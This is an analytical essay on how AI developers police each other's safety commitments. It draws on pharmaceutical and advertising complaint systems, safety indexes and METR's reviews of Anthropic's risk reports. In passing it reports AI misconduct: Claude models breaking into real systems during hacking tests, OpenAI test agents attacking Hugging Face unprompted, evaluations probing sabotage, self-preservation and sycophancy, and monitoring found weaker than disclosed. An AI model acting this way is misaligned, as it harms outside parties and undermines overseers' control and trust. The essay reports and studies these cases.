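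Anthropic's waiting period slows its research less than it seems to, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, waiting 14 days would lose the company about three days' work. The wait would cause a long delay only if new models were dramatically better at research than old ones, which is also when it would be most useful.

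If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest US rival and that rival kept going, the six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. Amodei puts US companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the same delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead.

But the loss depends on what rivals do in the meantime. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, the two companies could have slowed down without either gaining on the other. The commenter also suspected that American companies had become less worried about Chinese developers catching up, partly because the American companies had made it harder to train models on their outputs. Anthropic may therefore have chosen a time when caution would lose it relatively little ground to rivals.

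Another commenter questioned whether the delay was real. A developer that has just finished pretraining one set of models may spend the next few weeks refining them anyway, and could describe this normal gap as a pause. Anthropic was holding back several new models at the time, so it had other work for its chips. A third commenter replied that a false claim would be reckless because an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks earlier, and misleading its new shareholders could be expensive.

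The transfer of staff is harder to explain as a normal gap, because researchers securing computers or studying alignment are not making the next model more capable. According to InfoQ, these moves will continue over the long term, so they may set Anthropic back more than the six weeks, and its rivals will have more time to take advantage.

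## Whether criticism by rivals enforces a standard

AI developers have the expertise to recognise a careless release by a rival and a commercial reason to expose it. But a company that calls its competitor reckless may hope to win that competitor's customers, so its audience can't easily tell whether it is enforcing a safety norm or advertising. Drug companies and advertisers have faced this problem for decades. Their industries let companies file formal complaints against rivals and have a third party decide who is right.

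### Drug companies that report one another

In Britain and Sweden, the drug industry's trade associations write codes on how their members may promote medicines. For example, the codes ban misleading claims and the advertising of prescription drugs to the public. Regulators in both countries leave much of the enforcement to bodies that the associations set up, such as Britain's Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA).

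Doctors and members of the public can complain to these bodies directly, but a drug company must normally try to settle the matter with its rival first. If it then files a complaint and loses, it pays the administrative charge that its rival would otherwise have paid. This gives companies a reason not to file weak complaints just to harass a competitor.

Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, counted the complaints under both codes from 2004 to 2012.

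| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 933 | 916 |
| From rival companies | 243 (26%) | 255 (28%) |
| From health professionals | 370 (40%) | 68 (7%) |
| From the enforcement body's own monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Cases in which a company had broken the code | 597 | 536 |
| Average yearly charges, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

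The bodies found about 64 breaches for every 100 complaints in Britain and 59 in Sweden. These rates cover everyone who complained, so they do not show how often rivals in particular were right.

Companies paid charges of only about €51 per €1 million of sales in Britain and €140 in Sweden. By comparison, drug companies in the US spent 9% of their sales revenue on promotion in 2010, or €90,000 per €1 million, by one estimate that Zetterqvist and colleagues cite. The British and Swedish charges are meant to help pay for running the system, not to punish companies.

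Losing a case can still be expensive if the company has to withdraw a successful advertisement. The withdrawal may also help a rival win back sales, which gives the rival a reason to complain however small the charge is.

But the system did not stop companies from reoffending. Zetterqvist and colleagues found that 46 companies had committed at least one serious breach, and seven of them, including Pfizer and AstraZeneca, had each committed more than ten. Bayer kept promoting its impotence drug Levitra as fast-acting after three rulings against that claim. The Swedish bodies could order a company to publish a correction but had never done so.

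### What rivals left alone

In Sweden, drug companies must send much of their promotional material to an examiner, a physician appointed by the industry. The examiner's own monitoring led to 430 cases, far more than rivals brought. Rivals had therefore left many breaches unreported, even though much of the material was public. They may have had no competing product, settled privately or made similar claims themselves.

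Rivals are even less likely to report what they can't see. Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*, examined 74 British rulings on off-label promotion, the marketing of a drug for a use that regulators have not approved. Rival companies brought 42 of the cases, and doctors and other prescribers brought 16. Of the 72 cases in which companies targeted prescribers, 70 involved printed material such as advertisements and leaflets.

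In the US, whistleblowers inside drug companies exposed much more. One of the British rulings concerned an advertisement for Risperdal, an antipsychotic made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, that showed a figure in a playground beside the words "Prescribe early". This implied that the drug was suitable for children. The ruling carried a charge of £2,500. In the US, the government alleged that the subsidiary had promoted the drug for children for years, and had paid doctors to give talks while telling them to prescribe more of it. The settlement, which also covered other groups of patients, was $2.2 billion.

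The two British rulings about companies' internal practices both began with anonymous employees. An AI developer's rivals would also know little about its internal practices. They can see that a system card is missing, but they probably won't know that a manager cut a test short.

British drug companies now seldom complain about one another. According to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, rivals brought 2 of the 130 complaints that went ahead in 2023 and 9 of the 100 in 2025. In the earlier period, they had filed an average of 27 a year. Companies may be settling more disputes privately, which leaves no public record. Delay could also discourage them, because the PMCPA took an average of 52 weeks to complete the cases it received in 2024, and the campaign that prompted a complaint may be over by then.

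### Rivals in American advertising

American advertisers use their complaint system much more. The industry founded the National Advertising Division in 1971, when people were calling for the government to regulate advertising. The division now belongs to a nonprofit, BBB National Programs. Companies pay a fee to file a complaint, and the division decides simple cases within 20 business days.

According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), rivals brought 106 of the 143 cases that the division closed that year. Sixty-five of the rivals' cases ended in a decision about whether the claims were true, and in 60 of those the advertiser had to change or drop at least some of the challenged claims. Rivals' complaints were therefore usually justified, at least in part. But the filing fee encourages companies to bring only strong cases, so the figures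 are weak evidence about criticism that costs nothing to make.

The division cannot force anyone to take part. If an advertiser refuses to cooperate or to follow a ruling, the division announces this publicly and usually refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take legal action. In 2025, Vesync, which sells Levoit air purifiers, complained about claims that a competitor, DKSports, made for its replacement filters. DKSports gave no substantive answer, so the division referred the case to the FTC (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer DKSports to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025)). Of the cases brought by rivals that closed in 2025, ten ended in a referral to the government. BBB National Programs reports that advertisers who at first refuse to take part often change their minds.

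A company that complains about a rival can also expect the rival to complain back, and may then have to meet the same standard itself. In 2025, ZenBusiness, which helps people set up companies, challenged advertising by its competitor Tailor Brands, and Tailor Brands had to change or drop its claims. Tailor Brands then challenged ZenBusiness. The National Advertising Division accepted several of ZenBusiness's claims but recommended that it modify a comparison (*National Advertising Division Finds Certain ZenBusiness LLC Formation Services Claims Supported*, 2025).

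The division's announcements also carry a notice that nobody may use them for promotional purposes, so a company that gets a rival's false claim removed is not supposed to use the announcement in its own advertising.

### Telling enforcement from advertising

These systems suggest five things to check when one company criticises another:

- **An agreed rule.** The critic should cite a rule that its target has accepted. Otherwise it may be demanding whatever it happens to do well itself.
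- **A claim that outsiders can check.** Anyone can look for a missing document, but few people can check a charge that a rival does not care about safety.
- **A ruling by somebody else.** Without one, the audience has to choose between two companies that both want its business.
- **A consequence.** The target should pay a penalty or change what it does. If criticism changes only the target's public statements, it has enforced very little.
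- **The same rule for the critic.** A hypocrite can still be right, but its rivals have less reason to obey a rule that it ignores.

The drug codes are weakest on consequences because their charges are so low. No body rules on complaints between AI developers, so none of the three cases below received an independent ruling.

### The missing safety report for Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 but published no system card for it. The launch livestream showed the model solving an advanced maths problem and predicting the winner of baseball's World Series (Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025)). The company's safety practices were already drawing attention because a previous version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler days earlier.

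Researchers at two of xAI's rivals publicly criticized its approach to safety. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called it "completely irresponsible" and complained that xAI had released no information about tests for dangerous capabilities (Futurism, *Ring The Alarm*). Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless" and a departure from the practice of other major developers (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

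Rivals who criticized xAI could point to a loose promise it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024, to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. xAI had not joined the more specific promise that several other companies made at the White House in 2023, to publish a report with every major release that advanced the state of the art.

Anyone could confirm that the system card was missing, but outsiders could not check whether xAI had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results.

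xAI's rivals had an uneven record themselves. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Google had each released models before publishing their system cards. OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that it was not a frontier model. These lapses did not excuse xAI, but they made it easier to treat the rule as optional.

Some weeks later, xAI published a risk management framework and its first model card, its version of a system card. Rivals' criticism may have contributed, but xAI was also under pressure from the press, and in Seoul it had already promised governments a framework. No evidence shows how much each of these mattered.

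The documents were also weak, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. To guard against a model pursuing its own goals, xAI set a limit on dishonesty in a test called MASK, but a model could pass while being dishonest in almost half of the cases. AI Lab Watch objected that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and that the framework as a whole reduces risk very little.

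After the criticism, xAI published something, which was the step outsiders could most easily check. It is much less clear whether its safety work improved. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)).

A rival that spots a missing report from a large developer can now cite California's law, and the state can act on it.

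### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which is closer to an inspection than criticism is. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published their findings together in August.

The tests used simulated situations to see whether models would help with misuse, flatter users who held false or dangerous beliefs, sabotage a task or try to preserve themselves. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and some of their answers gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

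This criticism was more useful than a post on social media because each company described specific behaviour in named models, and other researchers could try similar tests on those models, which were already public. Anthropic also reported that one of its competitor's models had behaved well, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to attract customers. The companies tested each other, so neither could apply a test that it refused to face itself.

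But the exercise enforced no standard, because the companies had not agreed how often a model could help with misuse before its behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI said the tests were meant to identify "model propensities", the kinds of unwanted behaviour a model might show, rather than to assess threats in full. Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests "new and far from mature" (eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*). Because the methods were so uncertain, a company could reasonably dispute a bad result.

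The findings also came too late to affect the models' release, because customers were already using all of them. By August, OpenAI had released GPT-5. A rival's test would have more influence before a release, but the developer would then have to show a competitor an unreleased model, which is the kind of secret developers most want to keep.

The companies presented the project as a way to develop standards. Anthropic wanted to help the field mature and "establish production-ready best practices", and OpenAI said the joint evaluation demonstrated how developers can work together (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). If developers later agreed on common tests and a passing score, they could use the same exercise to enforce a standard. INPO's visiting inspectors worked in a similar way, but their grades could raise a utility's insurance premium.

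### The Pentagon contract

Six months later, the two companies were attacking each other over military contracts. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and OpenAI had announced its own deal. Amodei then wrote to Anthropic's employees that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater", and that many of Altman's comments were "straight up lies". The memo leaked within a week, according to Goldman's *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026).

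The memo does badly on the test for enforcement. The two companies set their own limits on military work and had no common rule. OpenAI had removed its explicit ban on military uses in 2024. Critics thought OpenAI's agreement left room for the surveillance of Americans. Outsiders could argue about the published terms but could not see how the military used a model on a classified network.

The public could not easily check Anthropic's conduct either. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that the US military used a system incorporating Claude to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran. This would not necessarily break Anthropic's rule against autonomous weapons if people made the final decisions, but the public had to rely on the company and the military for assurance that people had made them.

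Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic's refusal, which Axios took as a sign that putting competition ahead of safety may not win over consumers. This is some of the best evidence that the public can reward a developer for holding to a principle. Users may have been responding more to the refusal itself than to anything Anthropic said about OpenAI, since giving up a powerful customer is harder to fake than an accusation.

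The size of the reward is uncertain. Downloading an app is free, and a top chart position does not show how many people kept using the app or paid for it. Goldman reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown by 36% in two weeks, but attributes the company's rapid growth partly to demand for its coding models. Business customers who wanted a better programming tool may have chosen Anthropic without considering the Pentagon.

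The dispute did not clearly strengthen either company's commitments. Anthropic faced the immediate penalty for refusing, and in the same period it gave up its pledge to pause even if its rivals did not. Users who switched to Claude to support safety were rewarding one decision by a company that had just loosened another of its promises.

Altman had also made accusations, calling Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". OpenAI could have taken that complaint to the National Advertising Division, which reviews national advertising in any industry. Anthropic would then have had to defend its claims with evidence or risk a referral to the FTC. Developers have no similar forum for a charge of "safety theater".

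### Reasons to stay silent

Rivals can also criticise too little. When the public judges an industry as a whole, a company that exposes a competitor's failure may damage itself, so it may stay silent. In the Swedish drug cases, the examiner found hundreds of breaches that rivals had not reported.

AI companies are willing to insult one another, so if they keep quiet, they do so only on some subjects. In his post about Grok, Barak wrote that he had not wanted to comment on its safety "since I work at a competitor", and insisted that his objection was not about competition. He seems to have worried about looking self-interested rather than about harming the reputation of AI companies in general. A formal complaint system would reduce that worry, because the critic's motive matters less once somebody else has checked the facts.

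Barak and Marks also spoke as individual researchers on social media. A researcher can raise an alarm quickly that way, but a post does not oblige the researcher's employer to supply evidence, pursue the complaint or promise to follow the same rule.

Amodei's memo suggests that executives also hold back in public, since he made his harshest comments about OpenAI in this message to his own staff. But he mostly expressed contempt for OpenAI's conduct and motives, so the memo does not show that Anthropic was concealing knowledge of a particular safety failure.

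Advertising cases offer another hint that rivals may avoid challenging claims like their own. In 2025, the National Advertising Division ruled on claims about Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features, and it had opened both cases itself rather than in response to a competitor's complaint. In one of its AI cases that year, an advertiser claimed that its product made people more productive, but its study showed only that they felt more productive. Competitors that make similar claims have a reason not to invite the same scrutiny, though they may just as easily have thought the claims too minor to justify a filing fee.

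A developer that has weakened its own promises is also in a poor position to criticise others for doing so. Axios reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments by July 2026. The report that drew attention to this came from the Future of Life Institute, which sells no models. This is consistent with rivals tolerating one another's weakened commitments, but does not prove it. Better evidence would be records of what companies knew about a rival's failures and whether they raised them privately, as drug companies must before filing a complaint.

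A developer with a competitor clause may be eager to publicise a rival's carelessness because the same evidence could justify relaxing its own precautions. Its criticism may help to maintain the standard if it keeps those precautions, but if it relaxes them, even accurate criticism will have helped to lower the standard.

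## Whether outsiders can tell safe conduct from its appearance

A rival's accusation is most useful when others can check it, but outsiders can check little of what happens inside an AI company. They can read its safety framework and system cards and try its models, but they can't see how hard its testers looked for problems or how often a manager overruled them. If customers, recruits and voters reward whatever looks safe, competition may make companies look safer without changing how they behave.

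### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad used car. Sellers know whether a car is a lemon but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. That is too little for a good car, so owners of good cars stop selling. The average quality of the cars on sale then drops, and the price falls further.

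Careful AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose two developers license models to hospitals, and one spends more on testing. These figures are invented and are per licence.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including testing | $105 | $70 |
| Price a hospital would pay if it knew | $120 | $80 |
| Profit if hospitals can tell the two apart | $15 | $10 |
| Profit if they can't, and pay $100 to either | −$5 | $30 |

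Hospitals that cannot tell which developer is careful will pay $100, the average of $120 and $80. The careful developer then loses money on every licence, so it must leave the market or drop the extra testing. Once hospitals realise this, they will pay only $80. They can no longer buy the safer model, although it was worth $15 more to them than it cost to supply.

An audit could make it profitable to be the careful developer. If the audit costs $10 per licence and only a careful developer can pass, hospitals will pay $120 per licence to the one that passes, which leaves it a profit of $5. A written safety policy that costs $2 per licence would not help if anyone can write one, because the careless developer would publish one too and hospitals still could not tell the two apart. The smoke screen King and Lenox describe works in much the same way.

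The problem is worse for AI than for used cars. A driver soon finds out that a car is defective, but a hospital may use a carelessly tested model for years without encountering the rare failure that more testing would have prevented.

Some developers still take expensive precautions, so the market has not unravelled completely. Either their leaders value safety for its own sake, or some customers and recruits can partly tell safe conduct from its appearance.

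### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute tries to help outsiders tell safe conduct from its appearance by grading developers twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own documents, but the institute also used news reports, the results of standard safety tests and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

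The table compares companies' overall grades with their grades in two of the domains. "Information sharing" covers what a company discloses and how it engages with governments. "Current harms" covers how a company's models perform on safety tests, as well as privacy, past incidents and military use, so it comes closer to measuring conduct.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Current harms |
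|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | C− |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D− | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute gave it credit for a more detailed safety framework and for paying outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. Yet Meta did worse on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework. A customer who cares mainly about how models behave today might rank the three companies differently.

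xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the index the first time it did not return the survey. The institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. xAI may not have one, but by not answering the survey it also gave the institute less evidence of whatever it does have.

Small changes between editions may also come from the index itself. The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, on incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Reviewers can weight the indicators within a domain as they like.

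The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. It does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they seldom disclose enough. It also cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because the institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements that diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

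### Checking promises against documents

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

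The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have raised its members' scores, but its members are also leading developers with more reason to publish safety documents.

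Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, only three reached the top score of 66.7%, and the average was 17%. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right given those scores.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to describe how, and too much detail could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators for weight security, so others could probably say more without much danger.

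High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but half the companies made no models that generate sound or images and could satisfy the indicators without doing anything. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

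All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testers had covered every area of risk named in the commitments. This fits the prediction that firms keep visible promises more reliably than hidden ones. But the method alone could have produced this pattern, because the researchers counted only what companies had made visible.

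Careful companies may have more reason to publish than they realise. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough records can reduce a responsible developer's legal risk. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which may be a stricter standard than common practice. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. A developer could use its records to show that it had taken reasonable care, while a careless rival would have no such records.

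Records can also help a company's opponents in a lawsuit by showing that it knew about a danger and carried on. Lawyers for Canadian chemical companies had a similar fear about their industry's first statement of principles. Keeping records therefore appeals most to developers that expect their conduct to look good in court.

### Spending and sacrifice

A company's spending on safety may reveal more than its written statements. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. By this rough estimate, spending on safety jobs looks like a "rounding error" beside spending on making models more powerful. Headcounts are harder to inflate than promises, but they depend on which jobs a company calls safety work. An engineer who protects models from theft might count as safety staff at one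 company but not at another.

Expensive decisions can also support opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Amodei defended Anthropic with his list of expensive safety decisions. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had compiled a list of counterexamples, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a second framework that Calvin considered weaker because it had no binding rules for models used inside the company.

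Amodei called the deals and the research spending ordinary business and said the second framework gave Anthropic necessary flexibility. Both lists could be accurate. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic would have done if it cared less about safety, which neither list can show.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

An evaluator with access to internal records can compare them with what the public sees. METR staff did this in October 2026 with Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had published a redacted version in August, and METR read the internal one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own.

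Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

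After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but Anthropic is the developer that the Future of Life Institute graded highest for sharing information.

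The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on the internal report, so the reviewers could judge Anthropic's argument and examples but could not look for problems the report left out.

In May, METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic report. After reviewing it with the help of non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development.

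METR obtained much more access for a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private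 report. A doubling is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and a reader of the public version would not have known how close the company was to it.

METR spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and still could not settle how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

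Readers cannot repeat the calculation because of Anthropic's redactions, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

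Customers would have had almost no way to detect some failures. Anthropic announced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report.

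That disclosure made Anthropic look worse than a rival that had the same gap but never noticed it or kept quiet about it. If customers and journalists judge companies by the number of failures they admit, the most open company may end up with the worst reputation. Requiring every developer to look for such failures and report them would make the comparison fairer.

### What employees can tell outsiders

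Employees often know more than documents show. They can tell an evaluator which tests a team skipped, and they can warn a friend who is considering joining the company. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff for its November assessment, but such interviews are useful only if staff feel free to speak.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

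The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company objected to how the researcher had communicated with METR, although Korbak considered talking to METR part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules to protect its secrets, and it can enforce them most strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety.

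The dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if they were justified. Someone who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator has good reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating clearly which information staff may share with its embedded assessors and by letting staff share it without a manager present.

Meta's treatment of staff, like OpenAI's, affects what outsiders learn. The Future of Life Institute thought Meta's written policy for protecting whistleblowers was reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company. Someone grading Meta on the written policy alone would have missed this.

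### When the inspected firm chooses its inspector

Inspectors may also have reasons to be lenient. Vehicle owners in New York State can choose which private garage tests their cars' emissions, and the state restricts what garages may charge. Garages therefore have little room to compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail, which spares the owners an expensive repair and exposes other people to the pollution.

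*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which helps explain the leniency. New garages seemed to use leniency to win business when they entered the market. The study was observational, but the loss of customers is direct evidence of the pressure garages faced.

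Car inspectors have some discretion for good reasons, such as to avoid failing a sound car, but Pierce and Snyder explain in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* that they can also abuse it. An inspector can retest a borderline car until it seems to pass, or commit fraud by testing a cleaner car in its place. In 2011, after an undercover investigation, authorities arrested four inspectors in New York City and accused them of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for cars they had never tested (Automotive Fleet, 2011).

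Testing an AI model leaves even more room for discretion than testing a car, which either exceeds an emission limit or doesn't. An evaluator decides which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and how much uncertainty to accept, and so could be lenient without falsifying anything. The method of analysis can also change the result substantially, as it did with METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

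METR has less to gain financially than a New York garage. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. Few other organisations can do what METR does, so a developer that dismissed it could not easily find a more lenient replacement with the same credibility. But METR depends on Anthropic for access and cannot do its job without it.

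Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with people from AI labs. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

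METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to announce that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. But in both the October and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and outsiders cannot know whether a less friendly evaluator with the same evidence would have disagreed. Social ties could also influence which questions an evaluator asks, and its answers would not reveal that influence.

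Contract terms can limit some of these problems. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any text. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a finding before the company sees it. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports under the newer agreement for embedded staff. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay their reports.

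A right to disclose redactions is valuable because readers of a report that says only that a model is safe cannot tell how much evidence the company removed. If the evaluator can add that it relied on evidence withheld from the report, readers can at least trust the conclusion less.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. The Future of Life Institute has begun asking developers about each evaluator's financial ties, role in governance and commercial dependence on the company, so that it can distinguish independent tests from those that are only external. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. A repeatable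 test lets a second evaluator check whether the first was lenient.

The garage example may become more relevant when laws such as Illinois's create a market for AI audits. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor with only a few possible clients would have a strong reason to please each one. New auditors might be lenient to win their first contract, as new garages in New York seem to have been.

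A state could assign the auditors itself. According to a survey that Pierce and Snyder cite, 27 states left vehicle inspections to competing private firms, but 11 ran the test stations themselves. An assigned AI auditor would not have to please a developer to win its business. But the state would still need people with enough expertise to examine a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the developers or have friends there.

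## What could punish an AI developer that breaks a shared standard

An evaluator can report that a developer has broken a standard, but the developer loses little unless somebody acts on the report. INPO could rely on an insurer that raised premiums and a regulator that could close a nuclear plant. In 2026, AI developers had a serious accident, signed an accord at the White House and began planning an industry regulator, while three states prepared to enforce new laws. Each of these developments could help penalize developers that break a standard, but none does so fully yet.

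### Whether the Hugging Face incident was a shared threat

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but the incident worried people well beyond OpenAI.

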